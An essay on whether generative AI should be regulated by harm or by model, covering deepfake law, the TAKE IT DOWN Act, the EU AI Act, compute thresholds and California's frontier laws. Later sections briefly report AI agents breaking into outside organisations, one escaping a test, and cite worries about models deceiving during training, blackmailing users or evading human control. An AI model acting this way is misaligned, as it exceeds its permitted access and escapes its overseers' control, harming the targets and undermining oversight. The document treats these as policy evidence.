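# Regulating Generative AI by Harm or by Model, and Who Answers for Its Outputs

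## From a trained model to a harmed person: where the law can step in

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. Most of its output is harmless, but some of it hurts people. It can accuse a real person of an invented crime, write a stalker's messages, or turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one. Governments have responded with two broad kinds of law. A harm-based rule applies because of an injury or a wrongful act, such as harassment or defamation. A model-based rule applies because of features of the model itself, such as how much computation its developer used to train it, and it applies before anyone has been harmed. The choice between them affects who pays for prevention and who is responsible when it fails.

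A hypothetical case shows where each kind of rule could apply. A college student asks a chatbot for a degrading picture of a classmate. The chatbot produces one, and the student posts it on a page that most of their year reads. The classmate is nineteen, viewers can recognise her, and she did not agree to the picture being made or posted.

### The chain behind one picture

The work behind the picture began long before the student typed anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, describes the stages. Developers first gather and clean training data, often filtering out harmful material. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network over weeks or months, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, known as weights or parameters. In post-training, they refine the result,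 for instance by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The model is only the trained network that these stages produce.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) points out that most people reach a generative model through a system, meaning the product around it, with its instructions, filters, accounts and interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that gives people access to models such as GPT-5. The distinction matters in law because many of the controls are outside the model. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) lists filters on prompts and outputs, limits on how many requests a user can send, access controls and terms of use. A company can change any of these without retraining the model.

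The developer trains the model, the deployer offers or runs a service built on it, and the user prompts it. One company may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, or a small firm may rent access to another company's model and sell a chatbot under its own brand. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add the recipient, who, like the classmate, experiences the result but had no part in producing it.

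| Point where a rule could apply | What happens in the classmate's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sexual or abusive pictures enter the dataset or stay out | Developer |
| Model | Training makes a refusal more or less likely | Developer |
| System | Filters check the request and the picture; an account ties both to a person | Deployer |
| Prompt | The student describes the classmate or uploads her photograph | User |
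| Output | A picture appears on the student's screen | Deployer, by filtering; user, by asking again; partly chance |
| Publication | The student posts the picture | User, then the platform that carries it |
| Injury | People she knows see it and pass it on | Viewers and the platform, in part |

The same party does not always have both knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models can fail but not how people will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know how the models can fail. When the request arrives, only the student knows for certain who the person in the picture is and that she has not agreed to it.

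The table assumes a hosted model, which people can reach only through its owner's servers. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and alter. The student could run such a model on a laptop, without filters or an account. The student would then control the system and its output, and the developer would have little say over anything after release.

The EU's AI Act uses some of these words differently. Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints as amended in July 2026, defines a provider as a party that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The firm behind the chatbot is therefore normally a provider. The student is not a deployer, because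 using the chatbot to torment a classmate is a personal non-professional activity, and is subject to national criminal law instead.

### Why nobody wrote the picture in advance

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each candidate token $i$ the network computes a score $z_i$. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, usually by the formula that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out:

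$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that favours the top candidates when low and spreads the chances more evenly when high. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann use the unfinished sentence "In the summer, I like to go to the". Suppose "beach" and "pool" each score 2, "slopes" scores 0, and there are no other candidates. The software then picks "slopes" about 6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 16% at a temperature of 2. Over hundreds of tokens, these draws can make two answers to the same prompt quite different. Image generators commonly get similar variety by starting from random noise. Developers want this variety because it allows creative answers, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. Some variation remains even with sampling switched off, because other requests in the same batch and differences in hardware can shift the scores slightly.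 So the company shaped the odds without knowing which picture would come out. No employee drew the classmate's picture or looked at it before the student did, and the same prompt a minute later might have produced a milder picture or a refusal.

### What makes the picture unlawful

Whether anyone has broken the law depends on what the picture shows and, quite often, on facts that lie outside it.

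Suppose the image is a cartoon of the classmate as a pig. Posting it once is cruel but usually lawful. In most legal systems, harassment means a course of conduct that targets a particular person, causes alarm or serious distress, and has no legitimate purpose. Posting ten such cartoons may therefore qualify. Laws differ on the offender's state of mind. The US federal stalking statute requires an intent to harass, intimidate or do worse, while in England it is enough that the offender ought to have known the conduct was harassment.

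Now suppose the picture looks like a photograph and shows her stealing from a till. Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to at least one other person, that damages her reputation. American law generally also requires some fault on the speaker's part, such as carelessness about the truth. A picture can amount to a statement if viewers take it for a record of something that happened, which is why the pig cartoon does not count. Falsity and audience are both essential. If she did steal from the till, she has no claim, and if the student never shows the picture to anyone, she has none either. (Audience matters in another way for incitement, where the legal test looks to what a speaker is trying to make listeners do and how likely they are to do it.)

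If the picture is a realistic nude, the central issue becomes consent. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. In the United States the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish such images online, with up to two years in prison where the person depicted is an adult. For an AI-made picture of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

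- the defendant knowingly published it without her consent;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended harm or the publication caused it, psychological and reputational harm included.

For the offence to apply, the fake must also be one that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. Consent to making a picture does not establish consent to publishing it.

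The American offence requires publication, but Congress did not define "publish." The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court might not count a message to one other person, although at least one federal court, applying a different provision, interpreted publication broadly enough to include direct messages on Twitter. Generating and keeping the picture is not an offence under the Act. EU law steps in earlier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, concerns systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent to its generation, whether or not anyone posts the result.

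If the classmate is fifteen, most of these conditions no longer apply. Sexual images of minors, known as child sexual abuse material, are unlawful in themselves. Making or possessing them is ordinarily a crime even if nobody else ever sees them. Her consent would make no difference, and a prosecutor need not prove that the images are false or that the offender wanted to humiliate her, though the offender must generally have known what the material was. The EU's ban on systems that generate such material therefore has no exception for consent, only one for people with a lawful reason, such as police work or testing a system's safeguards. US federal law includes in its definition of child pornography pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears in sexually explicit conduct. Not every nude image of a minor meets that definition, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act has a separate offence for intimate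 images that don't. That offence does require intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor or to arouse someone sexually, and it carries up to three years in prison.

These differences limit what a company can do when its model produces an output. A filter can detect nudity and guess at age, but it cannot determine from the picture alone whether the classmate agreed, whether she robbed the till, or whether this is the student's tenth post about her.

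### Conduct, use and model

Dean Ball's newsletter post *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) divides AI rules by their target. A conduct rule forbids an act regardless of the tool used to commit it. A use rule governs AI in a specified setting or for a specified purpose, such as hiring or policing. A model rule, or model-based rule, applies to the model itself. Conduct rules and use rules are the two kinds of harm-based rule, though use rules fit that label more loosely because many apply before anyone is injured.

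Conduct rules and use rules are easy to confuse, but Ball offered a good test, which is whether the rule treats a person and software alike. The AI Act forbids using an AI system to guess people's moods from their faces in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, yet a teacher may lawfully guess a pupil's mood in the same way. This is a use rule because it forbids the act only when software performs it. A conduct rule would apply to both the teacher and the software. Ball preferred conduct rules because existing law already forbids most of the acts that matter.

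All three kinds of rule have now been enacted. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a conduct rule. Its ban on fakes applies whether they are made with machine learning, ordinary software or any other technological means, and a parallel offence covers authentic images. Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, is a use rule for automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas covered as including employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed model rules, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident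 reporting for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Only the first of these helps the classmate much. Colorado's law could matter to her if a college used an automated tool to decide on her admission. The three states' frontier laws would apply to a sufficiently powerful model even if no student misused it.

A single statute can combine several types of regulation. Ball described the EU's approach as use-level regulation, which is true of much of the AI Act, but the Act also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, while Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the main rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education will not apply until December 2027. The EU's new ban on systems that generate intimate images,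 in force since 2 December 2026, fits none of these types neatly, because for most general systems it works as a safeguard duty, which requires the supplier to take reasonable measures against a named harmful output.

### Before the harm or after it

Rules also differ in whether they apply before or after harm. A rule that applies before harm might require the developer to test the model, or the deployer to filter requests for nude pictures of real people, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a victim. Liability comes after harm, as a criminal penalty or as damages. To win a negligence claim, the classmate would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to her injury. Under strict liability, the company's care would be no defence, but she would still have to connect the injury to its product. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in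 *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call foreseeability a bedrock limit on legal liability in most cases. This limit is difficult to apply to a model that people can use for almost any purpose.

Some duties fall in between. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms built around user content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty applies only after the picture is posted, but it can stop the harm from growing. It is unclear whether the classmate can rely on it, because the removal provisions mention "intimate visual depictions" and not "digital forgeries". The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could read them either to exclude AI-made pictures or, given how the Act defines a forgery, to include them.

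Wang and colleagues are wary of rules that target technical features of models, but they accept that intervention before release may be necessary for weapons and similar dangers, where the damage would be catastrophic or irreversible. A posted nude is a far smaller harm, but it is also hard to reverse, because by the time a court punishes the student and awards damages, most of the year group has seen the picture. However, a filter strict enough to stop this student will also block some harmless requests.

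## The case for punishing harmful acts, whatever tool was used

Supporters of conduct rules would punish the student and let the company choose its filter. They believe that the student's act is what injured the classmate, and that a statute forbidding the act will still make sense when today's chatbots are obsolete. Their case rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

### Four premises

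The argument starts from the claim that societies have already decided which acts are wrong. Dean Ball argued in his Hyperdimensional post that murder, theft and fraud remain the same crimes whatever technology the offender uses. Where an old statute is too burdensome or fails to anticipate a new crime, he would have legislators amend it. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) made a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, pointing out that laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI. The firm invests in technology companies, including AI start-ups, so it stands to gain if developers face fewer rules. Perault thinks the authorities mainly need more capacity, such as prosecutors with the technical training to build a case around misused software. In October 2026, Chisholm was still pressing American legislators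 to start with existing law, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*.

Existing law had a gap, though, when the victim was a classmate. In October 2023, American high-school students used "nudify" tools to turn clothed photographs of two classmates into fake nudes. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the federal statute to that incident. The Act's duties for platforms began in May 2026, 31 months after the incident. Almost every state had passed some deepfake law before Congress acted, the reporter Peter Beck noted in the newsletter Court Watch, but Ohio still had none aimed specifically at deepfakes in September 2026.

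Legislators also have to define the offense in advance, and offenders can work around the definition. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Samantha Cole, 2026) describes a wave of altered photographs on X that put women in more revealing clothes, often without making them fully nude. Sometimes the Constitution limits the definition. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects keeping AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child, although the defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing them.

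A second premise is that a general-purpose tool has more uses than its maker can foresee. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bans fake product reviews. A model asked to praise a toaster cannot tell an owner who wants help with the wording from a spammer who has never seen it, so it makes sense that the ban targets the businesses behind fake reviews and not the makers of models. The programmer Jeremy Howard generalised the point in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. He wrote that the creator of a model can no more rule out harmful uses than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can, and that if the law makes such creators liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will build general tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that safety depends on context and is not a property of a model.

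Howard is right that no developer can guarantee that a model will never be misused. But a duty of reasonable care doesn't require a guarantee, and some misuses are easy to foresee. After October 2023, no maker of an image generator could plausibly be surprised by fake nudes of schoolchildren. His argument is therefore a strong objection to holding developers liable for whatever users do, but a much weaker one to requiring precautions against a short list of known abuses.

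Supporters of conduct rules also object that rules on development burden every developer without punishing wrongdoers or changing a fraudster's liability. Perault compared a model to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. He argued that American law also did not burden the protocols underneath the internet, websites and email, although people have used all of them to commit crimes. Start-ups already struggle to find the computing power and talent to compete with large firms, and he expected compliance work to widen the gap because a large firm can assign dozens of lawyers to it.

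The burden depends heavily on who has to comply. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover only the most powerful models, which few start-ups train. Perault's choice of a hammer as the comparison also favors his argument. Governments set safety standards for cars and also punish dangerous drivers, and hardly anyone thinks the standards are pointless because they aren't a means of punishing offenders. Perault would have to show that a generative model is more like a hammer than a car.

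The remaining premise is that nobody can recall a released model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a new rule for its developer doesn't affect their copies. Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) likewise argued that AI applications can no longer be contained, and concluded that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the frontier models. Offenders also have many tools to choose from. A refusal from any one company would have delayed James Strahler, the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, by only a few minutes. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models, according to figures from prosecutors that Beck reported.

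Yet irreversibility can equally support regulating models. If nobody can recall a dangerous model, it should be examined before release. Later punishment may be enough for harms on the scale of a single picture, but it plainly isn't enough for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

### Why Ball rejects use rules too

All four premises count against rules on models, but Ball thinks it would be a mistake to regulate uses instead. His example is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, where a researcher showed the model his face through a phone camera and had it guess his mood. The EU had just agreed to ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in every European school and office, and whether anyone thought that made sense.

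The ban looks narrower than Ball's question implies. It covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose" and using one to infer emotions, so its natural target is the manager who points a camera at an employee, not every phone with ChatGPT installed. But the manager's case still supports Ball's main complaint, since the same manager may lawfully read the employee's face unaided. In the Act's recitals, the EU's legislators justified treating the software differently by citing its doubtful scientific basis and the imbalance of power between employers and employees. Scale matters too, since a teacher notices a few faces while software can score a whole class all day and keep the record. A conduct rule against covert or continuous monitoring might address much of that without mentioning AI, but somebody would have to write it, and the problem legislators had before them was emotion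 recognition.

Ball was replying to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond had argued that regulating only "use" or "risk" sounds friendlier to markets but often gives the law a far broader reach than regulating the technology, citing the AI Act as an example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, because regulating uses requires checking what everyone does with everything, whereas a developer can comply with a rule on the technology by itself and leave its customers free. Ball called this a serious misunderstanding, since people like him wanted rules on conduct and opposed rules on use. A commenter on his post, evidently Hammond, agreed that conduct rules are better than the EU's approach, but argued that they are still broader in scope than a compute threshold that singles out a few frontier laboratories for oversight, and largely irrelevant to that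 threshold's purpose.

That is a good reply. Laws against fraud apply to everybody, and they are not a way to find out what the most capable models can do. Ball came close to accepting this even then. In the same post, he agreed that federal reporting requirements for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations were basically fine.

A year later he supplied some of the best evidence for Hammond's claim about use rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems making decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance, health care and the like. The word "decision" was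 so broad that it covered small choices leading to the final one. An employer who advertises a job on social media relies on an algorithm to decide who sees the advertisement, so posting it might have required an assessment, as might drafting the job description with a chatbot. Lawmakers proposed the same framework in at least a dozen states. By comparison, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

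Some of that breadth comes from bad drafting. Colorado's new law covers only tools that materially influence the important decision itself, and a legislature can exempt job advertisements in one sentence. But even a well-drafted use rule requires legislators to predict how people will use a general technology and which uses will matter.

People who hold the broader position often blur this distinction. Perault put "use" in his title, but nearly everything he asked for is a conduct rule or better enforcement of one. Howard did want use rules, for high-risk areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) also want use rules. In *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, they draw on their experience of building a system of AI agents that values companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. They consider hard guarantees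 from the technology practically impossible and would put guardrails on how people use it, through legislation and self-monitoring by companies.

### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

Conduct rules need enforcement to protect anyone, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest test of that so far. It sets criminal penalties for individuals and requires platforms to remove offending content.

The Congressional Research Service lists seven offences in the criminal part. Four cover publication, with separate offences for authentic and forged images and for adults and minors. The other three cover threats to publish that are made to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. Threatening to publish a forged image carries up to 18 months in prison if it depicts an adult and up to 30 months if it depicts a minor. The threat offences matter because a fake can do harm before anyone posts it.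 Strahler, for instance, sent women AI-made sexual images of themselves and threatened to send the fakes to their friends and families unless the women provided real ones.

The removal duty begins with a written notice from the person depicted or a representative. The notice must contain:

- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to its publication;
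- a signature and contact details.

The 48 hours start when the platform receives the notice. The duty covers platforms built around users' content, as well as sites and apps that deal in non-consensual intimate imagery as a regular part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Failure to comply is an unfair or deceptive practice under consumer law, so the FTC can act against the platform. Congress extended that power to non-profits, which are usually outside the agency's jurisdiction.

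### The record so far

Strahler's case shows what the criminal part can achieve and how long it can take. An Ohio woman received threats, stolen pictures and AI-made images from unknown numbers, and Beck reports that Strahler, a friend and former partner, was meanwhile texting her his sympathy. Police questioned him two days after she went to them, and he admitted sending the messages. They charged him with minor offences, and he resumed the harassment after his release. The FBI took over and arrested him only after more women complained. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. The new Act accounts for only a small part of that term, since its maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions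 of child sexual abuse.

The Department of Justice announced two more prosecutions in New York in May 2026. According to Beck, one defendant, aged 51, allegedly posted fakes of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The other, aged 20, allegedly published about 113 albums depicting at least 50 women, including pictures made from high-school graduation photographs. With Strahler, they brought the number of known federal defendants to three by July 2026, 14 months after the offences took effect.

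In May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests to remove intimate images or have no process for receiving them. It had already sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September it was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

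The nudify letters are less forceful than they sound. The FTC stated that it had made no formal determination of a violation, and it suspected the services only of giving victims no way to request removal. A service could fix that by adding a request form and still make nude images from people's photographs. None of the Act's seven offences forbids supplying the tool. The letters do show that the FTC treats AI-made pictures as covered by the removal duty, although the Congressional Research Service thought a court could rule either way on that question.

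### Can the law reach the offenders?

Critics of relying on conduct rules say that offenders are often anonymous, too numerous to prosecute, in another country or unable to pay. The record partly supports these objections, but less than one might expect.

Anonymous offenders can often be identified. The FBI identified the 51-year-old by matching his profile picture on the adult site with his driving-licence records. Companies that host models can also link requests to accounts. Techdirt noted that police have arrested several people for using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make child abuse images, in some cases after reports from X. xAI, which faces lawsuits of its own over Grok's images, sued a user in July 2026. A careful offender who runs an open-weight model on a laptop leaves no such record. But many people who make these pictures know the victim, and in the classmate's case many in the year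 group could probably name the student.

The harder problem is how few people are prosecuted. There have been only three defendants in 14 months, though anyone with a phone can use the technology, and prosecutors have concentrated on the most prolific and persistent offenders. If the chance of prosecution for one posted fake were one in a thousand, the two-year maximum would amount to an expected penalty of about 18 hours in prison. Raising the maximum would not help much, since criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Beck doubted that the Act would do much about isolated, targeted fakes by former boyfriends and classmates, which is our student's situation. State prosecutors and schools may do better there, but the federal record gives little reason for confidence.

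National borders have been less of an obstacle. In June 2026 American authorities seized two domains carrying thousands of fake nudes of famous women, after a tip from Italy, and French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run the sites. A similar operation followed in October. *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (Department of Justice, 2026) announced the seizure of two more sites, and *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026) reported the arrest of a 25-year-old Frenchman suspected of administering them. In September, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 sites under a 2023 New York law. The sites depicted about 1,200 people, and he said his office could act against any such site accessible from Manhattan.

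As for money, a prison sentence does not depend on the offender's wealth, but compensation does, and few students could pay much of it.

The seizures point to the best answer that supporters of conduct rules have, which is that the many offenders depend on a smaller number of businesses that the authorities can find. Strahler posted to a site in the Netherlands that Dutch authorities took offline in May 2026. In July the San Francisco city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. Payment firms may have the most leverage. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020 after reports of abuse videos there. Within days, and without a court order, the site removed every video from unverified uploaders.

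This kind of pressure works best against businesses. A nudify service that sells subscriptions needs a card processor, a host and preferably a place in an app store, none of which a student with a free model and a group chat needs. Even commercial sites come back. A large deepfake forum, MrDeepfakes, closed in May 2025 after an investigation by journalists, but the authorities still had 16 sites to seize between June and October 2026.

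It also suppresses some lawful speech. Miers accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm, yet she calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", and the incentives help to explain why. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty of up to $53,088, but the Act shields it from liability if it takes down a lawful image in good faith. The notice requires only a statement of belief and a signature, and 48 hours leaves little time to check either. A cautious platform will therefore remove an image before checking the claim, and someone who dislikes a lawful picture can exploit that. Payment firms have even less reason to distinguish lawful from unlawful content, since they can drop a whole category of customer.

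In Perault's hammer example, punishing whoever swings the hammer requires nothing of the shop, the landlord or the bank. But effective enforcement against deepfakes has required action from their equivalents, so a defender of conduct rules has to accept some duties on companies that did not commit the wrong. The dispute is then largely about which companies should bear those duties.

### Harm without an offender

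Conduct rules work least well when nobody meant to do anything wrong. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) cite the summer's incidents, in which badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models, so there was no user to punish. Hacking is a crime whatever the tool, but usually only if a person intended to break in. The victims could perhaps sue for negligence, but only after the attack. MacCarthy and Beier would therefore regulate research and testing directly.

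Dhar and Sedoc drew nearly the opposite lesson from Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. They took it as confirmation that developers cannot guarantee how the technology will behave, so they want guardrails around its use. Such guardrails would cover a bank that deploys an unreliable agent, but not an agent that escapes from a test before anyone has deployed it, unless testing counts as a use. If it does, the rule on use becomes a rule on development.

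Ball's position has moved in this direction. He and Ramakrishnan argued that deception and similar dangers can arise during training, where users have little ability to detect them, and that a use rule makes no sense when the danger is an AI system blackmailing its own user. They noted that identity fraud and distributing child abuse images are already illegal. For the newer dangers, they proposed a separate statute covering large developers, perhaps those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

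## The case for rules on the models themselves

Ball and Ramakrishnan joined an argument that began two years earlier. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, asked governments to set safety standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and to consider licensing them. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and law, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals can. They were concerned about much larger harms than one student's picture, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human control.

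### Why supporters would not wait for the harm

Liability does a poor job of making people careful in advance when the possible harm exceeds everything they own. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets could spend $20 million on testing that would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The testing is worth $1 billion to society. But it is worth only $10 million to the developer, which can never lose more than its $1 billion, so a company guided by liability alone would skip the testing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It shrinks as developers get richer, but damages still can't bring back people who have died, and the threat of prison may not deter a terrorist.

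Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why rules for particular industries would also fail to cover some of the gravest risks. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as training grows, but language models have sometimes abruptly acquired specific skills, such as answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Users also discover more abilities after release, as when they found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Second, determined users get around safeguards. Third, models spread. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people had posted the weights on several websites within a week.

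Supporters also argue that regulating models is more practical, because a regulator can identify the few companies at the frontier but cannot watch everyone with a phone. Representative Scott Franklin relied on this argument when he co-sponsored a federal bill in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he described the bill as focusing only on "the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work.

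The number of developers to supervise may not stay small, which weakens this case. Anderljung and colleagues themselves cite a Stanford team that spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. If dangerous abilities become cheap to reproduce soon after they first appear, supervising the leading developers cannot keep others from getting them. Supervision can still provide the smaller benefit of early warning, which leaves time to patch software or stock vaccines before the abilities spread.

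The argument from information is stronger, because it holds even if the models are fairly safe. Only the developer sees the training and the internal test results, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the public currently relies on large developers to find out what their systems can do. A company has obvious reasons to publish reassuring results and withhold worrying ones. If the risks are small, compulsory disclosure would help show that too.

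Finally, fixing a flaw in a model can protect everyone who uses a service built on it. Many businesses rent the same few models, so a developer's fix benefits their customers, who don't need to know the flaw existed. But mistakes spread the same way, and if a developer makes its model too cautious, every service built on it will refuse too much. The advantage also largely disappears with open-weight models, because their users can ignore the fix.

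### Counting operations

Legislators who accept this case have to define the models they mean before anyone knows what those models can do. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For language models a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This puts it above the EU's compute threshold of $10^{25}$ and below California's threshold of $10^{26}$.

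A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas tests of its abilities can't be run until the model exists. The threshold was meant to be approximate. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned $10^{26}$ in a footnote, as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached. They called compute an initial way of finding the relevant models, and warned that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute.

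The EU's AI Act has two layers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless the model is open-weight and free to use, the provider must also keep technical documentation and give the firms that build on the model the information they need. Above $10^{25}$ operations the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the exemption for open-weight models ends. The provider must then:

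- notify the European Commission within two weeks;
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The EU's threshold is less rigid than it looks, because a provider can try to rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities or reach justify it.

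Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The first test came quickly, after AI agents broke into outside organisations over the summer. The Commission's AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. This is good evidence for the argument from information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal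 investigations could open in December.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the agents, OpenAI's, escaped from a test. If the exemption applies, the EU's rule, which was meant to prevent harm, takes effect too late, because the harm came before the release. The Commission's better argument is probably that a company already selling general-purpose models has duties under the Act throughout their development, but no court has decided this.

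### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature tried to require more than disclosure in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and a late amendment limited it to those costing more than $100 million in compute. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer breached those duties and such a harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

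Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was being used in a high-risk setting.

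A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same $10^{26}$ threshold, so it did not really answer his objection to judging models by size. But it changed the burden on the developers it covers. They must tell the public and the state what they are doing, but SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care towards victims and no damages for catastrophes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out the main duties, which California shares with later laws elsewhere. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and decides when to use a model internally. Anyone releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report on its intended uses, restrictions and risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and employees who raise concerns are protected against retaliation.

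This is a much lighter law. A developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it has largely complied. But once a company has published its framework, regulators can penalise it for breaking its promises, and outsiders can compare the framework with those of competitors.

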